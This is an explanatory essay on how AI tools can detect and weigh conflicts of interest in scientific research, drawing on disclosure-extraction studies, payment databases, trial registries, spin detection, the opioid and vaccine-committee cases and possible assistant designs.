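DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested a tool called InfluenceMapper, which extracts these ties automatically. It builds on a method that Hardy, Ruths and King (2023), in *Who Controlled the Evidence?*, developed for reading disclosure statements. DeBono and colleagues applied it to 2,046 studies that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had included in its reviews of benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame. The work had four steps:

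1. A program called GROBID extracted the title, author list and closing sections from each PDF. It failed completely on 15% of the studies, mostly old scans, so people copied out the text by hand.
2. A version of the language model GPT-4o-mini, trained further on 7,861 labelled biomedical papers, listed every organisation named in the text.
3. The same model sorted each tie into one of 40 types. Twelve link an organisation to the study, for example by funding it or supplying data, and 28 link an organisation to an author, for example through employment or paid testimony.
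4. People decided which organisations counted as industry, using 189 keywords and searching online for names they did not recognise.

The researchers needed people for the last step because language models were poor at recognising industry-funded bodies with vague names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium. Even with their help, 1,492 of the 3,254 organisations remained unidentifiable or had an uncertain connection to industry.

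Two of the researchers then checked every industry tie that the tool had reported:

| | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ties that were correct: industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reported ties that were correct: industry gave an author a research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |
| Studies that disclosed industry funding | 39 (8%) | 47 (4%) | 39 (6%) |
| Studies that disclosed any industry tie | 75 (15%) | 78 (7%) | 84 (14%) |

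The tool was therefore reliable at identifying who funded a study, but much less reliable at identifying who funded an author. For aspartame, it reported about 102 research grants to authors, and 47 of them were wrong. An assistant that repeated such output unchecked would accuse many scientists of taking money they never received. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

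These percentages show how often a tie the tool reported was real, but DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many disclosed ties it missed. GROBID also failed to extract the employers of about half the authors. Even so, the team found 52 studies in which an author worked for an industry organisation but disclosed no personal tie to one.

The results also show who funds research on each substance. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, funded ten of the benzene studies, the Cobalt Institute funded nine of the cobalt studies, and NutraSweet, a maker of aspartame, funded ten of the aspartame studies. Some companies only supplied laboratory materials, so not every tie is a conflict of interest. DeBono and colleagues warn that even a few industry studies can weaken an official assessment by adding uncertainty, though they did not examine whether that happened here.

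InfluenceMapper uses only what authors disclose, so its counts are a lower limit. A ghostwritten paper that declares no conflicts would be classed as independent. A disclosed sponsor can also have a name that doesn't show whose interests it represents. DeBono and colleagues give the example of the Center for Truth in Science, which supports research on glyphosate, talc and other disputed substances but does not clearly disclose where its own money comes from.

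Other researchers are building similar tools. *The Search for Conflicts of Interest* (Gaur, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare disclosures in two toxicology and pharmacology journals. Researchers at Ohio State University used AI to read the disclosures in more than 2,000 cancer trials, and found that 72.6% had at least one author with a tie to the company whose product was being tested (Chapman, 2025, *Under the influence?*). A warning on nearly three-quarters of trials doesn't help a reader choose between them. It would be more useful to report the kind of tie and who had it, since a lead author's job at the company matters more than a junior author's one-off speaking fee.

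### Payment records

An AI can check some conflict-of-interest declarations against the payments that companies report. US law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay physicians, several other kinds of clinician, and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, publishes the reports every June in a database called Open Payments. The data for 2025 contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, according to CMS.

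Declarations often disagree with payment records. *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 studies that compared the two. The average discrepancy rate was 81% for articles, 66% for individual authors and 33% for the money. The rate for authors ranged from 8% to 99% across studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular field.

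Later studies of single fields also vary widely:

- Pelvic mesh: 101 of 247 American physicians who wrote about these surgical implants declared no conflict although companies had paid them, according to *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*.
- Surgery: 82 of 683 authors of talks at a surgical society's 2023 and 2024 meetings had significant payments but disclosed nothing, as *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* reports.
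- Psychiatry: authors in two leading journals left out 14.2% of the $4.54 million they had received, according to *Behind the Paywall* (2025), though only 27 authors met its criteria.

Many of these omissions are minor. In the studies that Taheri and colleagues combined, most of the undisclosed payments were for food, drink, travel or lodging, and authors were more likely to leave out small sums. Authors most often explained that the payment seemed irrelevant, but a median of 45% of the undisclosed payments were directly or indirectly related to the work. An AI should report the amount, date and purpose of a payment, and whether the payer sells the product under study, because "undisclosed conflict" could refer to a meal or a six-figure consulting contract.

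The database also has large gaps. It covers clinicians, so it leaves out a toxicologist with a PhD, and it does not cover makers of pesticides, soft drinks or fuel. Flood, Mintzes and colleagues ran into the first gap in *Accuracy of Conflict of Interest Disclosure Among Australian Clinical Trial Authors*, which used a similar Australian database. They found undisclosed conflicts in 47% of 120 drug trials, but could not check the 36% of Australian authors who were not clinicians. The rate of nondisclosure was about the same whether or not a journal followed the leading international standard.

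Companies can also ask CMS to delay publishing payments for research on new products. After a few years, CMS moves records out of the searchable database, as it explains in *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026), so an AI checking an older paper would find nothing through the search page and would have to download the archived files. Enforcement is light. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) reports nine warning letters, four completed audits and no fines that year.

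A company could legally avoid the database by paying a scientist who isn't a clinician, or by giving the money to a medical society or patient group. An AI that finds no record should say so and explain what the database covers, instead of calling the author independent.

### Documents released by courts

Company files can reveal ties that appear in no declaration or database. The University of California, San Francisco, hosts a searchable archive of millions of tobacco company documents, along with files from other industries.

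J.J. Boddewyn put his name to reports on tobacco advertising bans for the International Advertising Association in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing a connection to the industry. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes an archived Philip Morris memo requesting $6,000 for him to prepare a report that would, among other things, refute claims that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. Before researchers found the memo, Boddewyn had acknowledged some ties, writing in a 1989 journal article that he was biased because he had served as a paid expert witness for the industry.

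An AI could search an archive for every author in a bibliography, which people rarely do. It would need to confirm it had the right person and read the whole document, since the tobacco companies had some reason to complain about being quoted out of context. A document, such as the Monsanto email about possible signatories, is also better evidence of what a company planned than of what a scientist did.

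The archives mostly cover companies that have faced lawsuits, and documents usually appear in them only years after the event. A company can keep sensitive matters out of its files by discussing them over the phone, or try to keep them confidential by sending them through its lawyers. Finding nothing about an author in them is therefore very weak evidence that the author is independent.

### Registered plans and comparators

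An AI can also look for problems in the study itself, whoever paid for it. Researchers now register most trials in advance, so an AI can compare the article with a dated plan. The most important thing to compare is the primary outcome, the measurement researchers chose beforehand to decide whether the treatment worked. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that it will do significantly better than placebo on at least one, and researchers who choose the primary outcome afterwards can pick that one.

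ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so an AI can check whether the registered outcome changed and whether the trial had ended by then. A change can have an innocent reason, such as a request from a regulator. A sponsor can also avoid an obvious mismatch by registering a vague outcome like "improvement in pain", which fits several scales and many points in time.

Registries also list trials that never produced an article. An AI could count them to estimate how many results a company had to choose from, a number that readers in the propagandist model did not know. But this works mainly for clinical trials. About 80% of the studies with industry ties in DeBono and colleagues' sample, including laboratory work on cells, examined how a substance might cause cancer, and scientists seldom register that kind of research.

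A registry entry usually names the comparison treatment too, and often its dose. An AI could check whether doctors at the time considered that treatment and dose good care. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, gives the relevance of the comparison treatment as one reason readers need to know about conflicts of interest. A placebo is easy to spot, but an AI would need a specialist's knowledge to be sure that the dose of a rival drug was slightly low.

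### Conclusions that go beyond the results

Spin means presenting results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. It is common in abstracts, which are often all that people read. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers checking by hand found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. A recent audit of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, found spin in 25, most often as optimistic wording such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging" (*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*).

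*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) describes a simple way to look for spin. The team took 250 cancer trials from seven major journals, 104 of which had failed on their primary outcome. They used three OpenAI models to classify each trial as a success or failure, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the whole abstract. If a model classifies a trial as a success from the conclusions but as a failure from the whole abstract, the conclusions may be misleading.

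The best model, o1, was right about 92% of the trials from the conclusions alone and 97% from the title and full abstract. It changed its answer from success to failure on ten trials:

- Six left the primary outcome out of the conclusions.
- One reported an improvement only in a subgroup of patients.
- One mixed the failed primary outcome with better secondary ones without saying which was which.
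- Two were false alarms. Their conclusions correctly said which treatment was better, but the model did not realise that it was the comparison treatment.

Windisch also reviewed ten of the failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, and one of them had a similar problem. At that rate, the method would have missed about nine misleading conclusions among the roughly 90 such trials, as many as it caught, but a sample of ten is too small for a firm estimate. The study covered only trials with two groups and one primary outcome, and it did not compare industry-funded trials with others.

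Authors could pass this test by mentioning the failed outcome in half a sentence and then praising the drug at length. A company could also run the test on its own drafts and reword them until they passed. That would still be an improvement, because readers would learn that the trial had failed.

An assistant would have to run the check as a separate step, because a model may not correct for spin while answering a question. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and, as Windisch notes, found them more susceptible to spin than people are.

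### The panel and the journal

When a claim rests on an expert panel, an AI can look up who convened it, who paid for it and what ties its members had. Guidelines usually name the organisation and the members, and many now include declarations of interest. Like declarations in journals, these can be incomplete. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, searched Open Payments for 149 physicians who had declared no financial interests while writing guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, and found payments to 81 of them.

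It is harder to find out who funds the organisation, because American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly. A company can therefore support a medical society for years, and the society can convene a panel that truthfully reports no industry funding. An AI can look for sponsors in annual reports and conference programmes, but it took a Senate investigation to establish how much opioid makers had given to pain societies.

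A journal's record can also signal a conflict of interest. At *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which published the glyphosate review, 96% of the tobacco and nicotine papers in one period had authors with industry ties, and none was negative. A reader could have predicted that a tobacco paper there would not be negative before opening it, so its publication was almost no evidence that the product was safe.

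Forty-two scientists had signed a letter much earlier, in late 2002, criticising the journal's industry ties and frequent failure to disclose conflicts of interest. The journal's editor, Gio Gori, had earned millions as a tobacco consultant, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Brokers of junk science*. The publisher's spokesperson responded by citing an editorial in which Gori defended the journal's objectivity and its more than 600 peer reviewers.

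An AI should still be careful about judging a paper by its journal's reputation. The 96% covers one subject over two and a half years, so it does not show that the journal's papers on cobalt, for example, are wrong. A company could also send its papers elsewhere once a journal became notorious. The 22 studies funded by trade associations in DeBono and colleagues' sample appeared in 16 journals.

### How many separate sources there are

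Even without funding information, an AI can test a consensus by tracing each citation back to the study that produced the data, grouping those studies by dataset, laboratory and, if known, sponsor, and counting the groups. For leaded gasoline in 1960, most citations would have led back to the Kettering Laboratory.

Citation databases make it easy to find which papers cite a study, but an AI would have to read each citing passage to learn what the citation was supposed to support, and then check whether the original study supports it. It would also need access to old papers, many of which are behind paywalls or exist only as scans.

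A sponsor can raise the apparent number of independent sources by paying several laboratories. The nine studies that the Cobalt Institute funded appeared in six journals, so an AI that treated each journal as a source would count six. Grouping by sponsor would reduce these to one, which is probably too few if different scientists designed and ran the experiments, but the AI could report both counts.

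Finally, an AI can compare the results of sponsored and independent studies. DeBono and colleagues suggest grouping studies this way by their disclosed ties. The funding matters much less if both groups of studies find the same thing, but if they disagree, readers need to know that before they see the average result.

Hidden funding makes sponsored and independent studies look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of sponsored studies and 50% of independent ones favour a product, a gap of 30 percentage points. If 30 sponsored studies with no disclosure are counted with 100 independent ones, 57% of the apparently independent group will favour the product, and the gap will shrink to 23 points. The comparison also fails if there are no independent studies of the question.

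### The opioid consensus in 1998

In 1998, doctors were learning that patients who take opioids for chronic pain rarely become addicted. The table applies these checks to that belief, and the last column shows whether someone could have found each answer then.

| Signal | What a check would find | Public in 1998? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding of the main studies | The 1980 letter and the 1986 paper appeared years before OxyContin, so their dates gave no hint of Purdue's involvement | Yes |
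| Authors' disclosures, employment and acknowledgements | The 1996 statement's chairman was a paid speaker for Purdue, according to later lawsuits | Apparently not |
| Payment records | Open Payments has full-year data only from 2014 | No |
| Court-released documents | Purdue's files came out in later lawsuits and investigations | No |
| Registration and changed outcomes | There was no long-term trial comparing opioids with no opioids to look up | Yes |
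| Comparator | The 1986 paper described 38 patients and had no comparison group | Yes |
| Conclusions beyond the results | Teachers applied a letter about hospital patients to years of treatment at home | Yes |
| Who convened the panel | Two societies of pain specialists | Yes |
| Who paid the societies | Purdue and other opioid makers, though mostly after 1996 | Mostly not |
| Panel members' ties | The only consultant had co-written the 1986 paper | Yes |
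| Separate sources of data | Very few, and the best known were the letter and the 38 patients | Yes |
| Citations that lead back to one source | Many papers relied on the letter, and the 1996 statement cited nothing | Yes |
| Sponsored and independent results | There were no long-term trials of either kind to compare | Yes |

In 1998, an AI that checked only for financial ties would have found very few and might have called the consensus independent. If it had also examined the studies, it would have found that hardly anyone had tested the claim. Examining the studies would also have been fairer to the use of opioids for cancer pain, which many of the same specialists and companies promoted with better reason.

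The example relies on hindsight, because we already know which letter to look up. Doctors in 1998 also followed a lot of sound advice that rested on small studies, and these checks would have raised doubts about some of it.

The letter was not yet online, so an AI would have had to rely on papers that cited it. A later count found that 81% of citing papers left out that the patients had been in hospital. At that rate, an AI that read ten at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one that mentioned it. It would then have needed to give that detail more weight than the other papers' agreement.

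## Setting the size of the discount and guarding against its misuse

An assistant that finds a manufacturer's name in a trial's funding statement has to decide how much less to trust the result. Ignoring the funding would make the assistant too easy to mislead, but rejecting the trial would discard good evidence and let people discredit a finding just by pointing out who paid for it.

### Shrinking the evidence without reversing it

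Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. An independent trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, and should raise the probability that the drug works to 94%. Now suppose the manufacturer runs the trial and picks a comparison that favors its product, which raises the chances of a positive result to 90% if the drug works and 25% if it doesn't. The ratio falls to 3.6, and a positive result should raise the probability that the drug works to only 78%.

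These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. A positive sponsored trial would count against the drug only if useless drugs were more likely than working ones to give the company a good result, which is hard to imagine. At worst the ratio falls to 1, as it might for a ghostwritten review, and belief stays at 50%.

A sponsored study whose result goes against the sponsor deserves extra weight. On the same numbers, a negative independent trial should lower belief that the drug works to 17%, and a negative sponsored trial should lower it to 12%, because the company had made it very unlikely that a working drug would fail. Hegsted's dairy-funded study of saturated fat is an example of such evidence.

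Two trials from one sponsor may share a bias. If they didn't, two positive results would have a combined ratio of 3.6 × 3.6, or about 13, and belief would reach 93%. But if the first trial succeeded because of a weak comparison, a second trial with the same comparison will probably succeed too. If the second trial's chance of a positive result, given the first, is 95% when the drug works and 70% when it doesn't, it contributes a ratio of only 1.36, and belief reaches 83%.

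The measured funding effect gives only a loose guide to the right discount, so an assistant that stated an exact one would be mostly guessing. If half of all tested drugs work, the invented rates would make sponsored trials positive 1.35 times as often as independent ones, close to the 1.27 that Cochrane measured for drugs and devices. But rates of 95% and 15% would fit about as well, and they give a ratio of 6.3 instead of 3.6. Part of the 1.27 may also reflect companies choosing better drugs to test.

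### How doctors discount sponsored trials

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote abstracts for trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the abstract named a drug company as the funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funder. They identified 503 internists for the study, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, but only 269 took part, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

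The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. When a company had funded a trial, they thought less of its methods and were less willing to act on its findings. They trusted NIH-funded trials most, according to NEJM. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors had downgraded high-quality and low-quality industry trials by similar amounts.

That worried the researchers. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), they thought a trial's credibility should depend largely on its rigour. They saw the doctors as prejudiced against good work, and an editorial in the same issue of the journal was titled "Believe the data". The doctors can also be seen as prudent, because an abstract can show that a trial was large and blinded, but not how many other trials the company ran. If a company runs six trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive,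 it has a 26% chance of having at least one impressive abstract to publish.

The prudent reading seems right that even rigorous industry-funded trials deserve some discount, since the funding effect persists among trials that pass the standard quality checks. It is less convincing about how large the discount should be. A company can't easily run six large trials and hide five, so a large registered trial should lose less credibility than a small unregistered one. The doctors also knew the study was about funding disclosures, and some may have answered as they thought a critical doctor should.

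Other experiments give mixed results on whether readers respond to industry ties at all. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier experiment in which *BMJ* readers found an article on shingles less believable when its authors appeared to work for a drug company. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Dutch psychiatrists found a trial of a fictional antipsychotic about equally credible whether or not they saw that industry had funded it. Psychiatrists who received visits from sales representatives, or money from companies, found it more credible than the others did. An AI trained to imitate doctors' judgments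 could therefore learn to discount industry-funded research too bluntly or not at all.

### Whether funding belongs in a quality rating

Systematic reviewers have also argued over whether a trial's funding should count against it. Cochrane reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias on standard items such as randomisation. In 2013 Lisa Bero argued in a Cochrane editorial that the ratings should include funding, because the sponsor's influence remains after reviewers have accounted for the standard items. The statistician Jonathan Sterne answered in a companion editorial that funding is not itself a flaw in a trial, and that reviewers should directly rate the ways a sponsor can bias one, such as selective reporting. Cochrane kept funding out of the standard items, including in its 2019 revision, but it expects reviewers to record who paid for each trial.

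Sterne would be right if reviewers could see everything a sponsor did. Once they knew about the weak comparison and the unpublished trials, they would learn nothing more from the sponsor's name. Bero's argument depends on what reviewers can't see, and the evidence so far suggests they miss a good deal. Funding should therefore count for less as a reader learns more about how a trial was done.

Applying the discount twice is also a mistake. In the example above, sponsorship divides the likelihood ratio by about 4.4, from 16 to 3.6. If an AI applied that discount once because the comparison was weak and again because the company chose the comparison, it would get 0.8 and treat a positive trial as evidence that the drug fails.

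In a 1993 essay in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called the growing attention to conflicts of interest a "new McCarthyism in science", after the 1950s campaign in which Americans lost their jobs over alleged communist ties. He thought readers should judge work on its merits and that labelling its authors as conflicted encourages people to dismiss it unread.

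Rothman had a point about readers who can examine the work. Who paid a company's consultant to reanalyze public data doesn't determine whether the reanalysis is correct, and a reader with the data can check it. Most readers of a trial can't check what happened and have to rely on the authors' word. People ordinarily give less weight to someone's word when that person has money at stake, and they can do so without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

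### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment published in 2005. Volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then estimated how much money it held with advice from people who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Those who gained from high estimates inflated their advice, and inflated it further when they knew the listener would learn about their incentive. Listeners who learned of the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than listeners who weren't told.

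Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects a discount may exaggerate to offset it, and disclosure may ease the adviser's conscience because the listener has had fair warning. The volunteers were strangers with no reputation to protect, so a scientist who will have to face critics may behave better.

If companies knew that a widely used AI assistant discounted sponsored conclusions by a fixed amount, they could word their conclusions more strongly to compensate. A discount that depended on the trial's comparison treatment, its registered outcome and the number of trials left unpublished would be harder to offset, because the easiest way to avoid it would be to run a better trial.

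### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Accusations of conflicts of interest can also create doubt about sound advice. On June 9, 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay that his department republished, he wrote that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee. He acknowledged that most members probably meant well, and blamed a system that he said enforced a "narrow pro-industry orthodoxy".

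This charge of manufactured consensus has the same form as the accurate account of opioid prescribing, so an AI has to judge it by the committee's actual conflicts of interest and the evidence behind the advice.

Most of the details Kennedy gave were about past events. In 1997, four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing rival products, and regulators later found that the vaccine had severe side effects. A 2009 inspector general's report found omissions in 97% of members' disclosure forms. At a Senate hearing, Kennedy had turned a similar figure into the much stronger claim that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. An incomplete form may hide a conflict, but it doesn't show that one exists. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* notes that his statement on the dismissal did not detail any conflicts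 among the sitting members.

*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) counted the conflicts that members reported at the committee's voting meetings. In 2000, an average of 42.8% of members at a meeting reported one, so the old criticism had some basis. By 2024 the average was 5.0%, or less than one member at a typical meeting of 14. Most of the conflicts were research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members had reported consulting fees, shares or other personal income. Members reported these conflicts themselves, so the figures may miss some, but they also include some relationships that had already ended.

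Only one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health. She had run vaccine trials and stayed out of decisions on those vaccines. Under the rules described in CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a conflict must also sit out votes on the manufacturer's other products and on competing vaccines.

One way to test such an accusation is to remove the conflicted members and count those who remain. That would have left half of the rotavirus panel in 1997 and 16 of 17 members in 2025. The seventeenth was already taking no part in the relevant votes.

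The CDC presented its data in a way that made conflicts of interest look more common. In March 2025 it put members' disclosures since 2000 into a public search tool that lists only people who declared a conflict. Even if every entry was accurate, visitors couldn't see how many members had nothing to declare. A post about the tool on X drew 28.4 million views.

Kennedy also argued that the committee was a "rubber stamp" because it had never recommended against a vaccine. That would be a serious criticism if the committee had given the same advice whatever the evidence. But vaccines reach the committee only after regulators have reviewed them, and it did not treat them all alike. For adults aged 27 to 45, for example, it left the decision about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) to individual patients and their doctors because the benefit varied.

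One reason he gave for the dismissal was that, without it, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. That reason would apply equally to a committee with no conflicts of interest, so the dismissal itself is weak evidence that the conflicts were serious.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. By the end of 2025 the new committee had voted against flu vaccines made with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and had stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination. In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decisions for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

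The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026, Judge Murphy held that the new committee probably broke a law requiring balanced advisory panels (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Murphy found that at most six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The government had argued that all of them had advanced degrees and relevant expertise from a range of fields. The judge blocked 13 appointees from serving and suspended the committee's votes and the January cuts.

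The administration appealed only the part about the appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 6, some of the appeal judges questioned whether Murphy had justified that part. Kennedy had presented his effort as restoring trust in vaccine advice, but it had left the country without a working committee to give that advice. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

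Vaccine experts are still open to criticism, but even someone who believed every accusation should have done no more than give the committee's advice less weight and look harder at the studies. Public agencies and universities in many countries have studied childhood vaccines using their own health records, whereas hardly anyone had tested long-term opioid treatment when doctors were starting to trust it.

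### Lawsuits, causes and careers

Two of the new members, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had interests too. Both had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, according to BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP’s Conflicts of Interest Are ‘a Red Herring’*. Malone said this work had ended six years earlier, Scientific American reported. Plaintiffs' lawyers, much like companies, choose experts whose views already help their case, so those experts' testimony needs the same kind of discount.

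Litigation money has done serious damage in this field. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. He did not tell readers that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers was paying him. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. An AI that checked only for drug company money would have treated the paper as independent.

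Advocacy groups and their staff also have something to lose if a danger turns out to be small, and scientists have careers to protect. Joe Ross, a Yale professor, told BioSpace that many of the new committee members had "intellectual conflicts of interest" because of their established fears about vaccines. Kennedy could say the same of experts who have spent their lives promoting vaccines. If a firm opinion counts as a conflict, every expert has one, and the label no longer distinguishes between them. Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that people should use the term only for financial interests, partly because stretching it draws attention away from money.

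Another reason to treat a sponsor's money differently from ambition is statistical. Scientists who each want to be proved right will often want different things, so many of their errors cancel out, whereas scientists who share a sponsor are likely to err in the same direction. If the errors of ten ambitious scientists have a correlation of 0.1, their ten studies are worth about five independent ones. If a shared sponsor raises the correlation to 0.6, the ten studies are worth fewer than two. Career incentives can also push a whole field one way, for instance when journals prefer striking results, and an AI should then discount the field's striking results whoever paid for them.

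### Four designs for an AI

A developer could build an assistant to handle this in at least four ways. Suppose a pregnant woman who had tested negative for hepatitis B asked the assistant in January 2026 whether her baby should have the vaccine at birth.

| Design | What she might hear |
|---|---|
| Follow the consensus as stated | The CDC leaves this to parents and their doctors |
| Discount by funding | Studies that manufacturers paid for count for less, so the case for the vaccine is weaker than it looks |
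| Report the consensus and how independent its evidence is | The CDC changed its advice after Kennedy replaced the whole committee, and the main paediatric society is suing to reverse the change. Here is what studies without industry money found |
| Reassess the evidence directly | The assistant's own estimate of the benefit and the risk |

Following the stated consensus is the simplest design, and it gives good answers on most questions. It also keeps an assistant from abandoning sound advice whenever someone makes an accusation. But someone else decides who speaks for the experts. In 1960 a laboratory funded by the makers of leaded gasoline largely filled that role, and in late 2025 a committee chosen by one official did. The rule also doesn't cover disagreements between the official body and the medical societies.

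Discounting studies by their funding would have helped with lead, but it gives companies a reason to hide their funding. If a company openly paid for a trial, the result would count at a ratio of 3.6, but if it hid its role behind a neutral-sounding institute, the result would count at the full 16. Companies also pay for most of the large drug trials, so a heavy discount would push the assistant towards smaller and often weaker studies. And opponents of any finding could weaken it by getting it labelled as industry-funded.

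The third design gives the user the most information, but a true caveat can mislead as a false one would. A user who hears that manufacturers funded many vaccine trials may conclude that nobody knows whether vaccines are safe. Tobacco companies used true statements about other causes of cancer in roughly this way. The assistant can reduce this risk by stating, along with the caveat, whether independent studies agree, and by describing the evidence this way for every answer, not only on subjects where someone has complained. Nobody has shown that users would then discount by the right amount, and the experiments on doctors suggest that many would discount too uniformly or not at all.

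An assistant that could weigh evidence well could reassess the evidence itself and would not have to rely on captured experts at all. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models weigh evidence on 6,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a type of cancer cell. The researchers showed models up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. They chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

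Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, would rank a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues scored these by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that. They mostly set their probabilities too low. Telling them to start from 50% helped modestly but made them worse at ranking.

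Every model also overreacted to individual results, some much more than others. Overreaction could cancel a funding discount. If a model's updates were twice as large as they should be in log odds, it would treat a sponsored trial with a ratio of 3.6 as if the ratio were 13. Its belief in the drug would rise to 93%, almost as high as an independent trial would justify.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3, to give accurate probabilities. The best version scored 0.177 and ranked hypotheses better than either frontier model. So developers can partly fix poor calibration, and both frontier models already have stronger successors. The test was also artificial. It used short structured summaries instead of papers, and none of the summaries included who had paid for the work.

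Igoe and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how models respond to conflicts of interest. A researcher could show a model the same trial with and without a funding statement and record how far each version moves its estimate. The difference would be the size of the model's discount, which earlier experiments could not measure for real studies. Measuring it matters because general warnings to be critical did little to make models more selective. To learn whether the discount is right, the researcher would need sponsored trials whose claims independent researchers have since tested.

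A developer could use the same trials for training, so that the discount reflected how well sponsored findings had held up rather than anyone's opinion of industry. But the discount might not carry over to other subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept only 26% to 70% of the performance it would have had with training in all three. Its probabilities were still on a sensible scale, but they largely failed to separate more likely hypotheses from less likely ones. A discount learned from drug trials could be wrong for pesticides, where companies register few of their studies and independent tests are scarcer.
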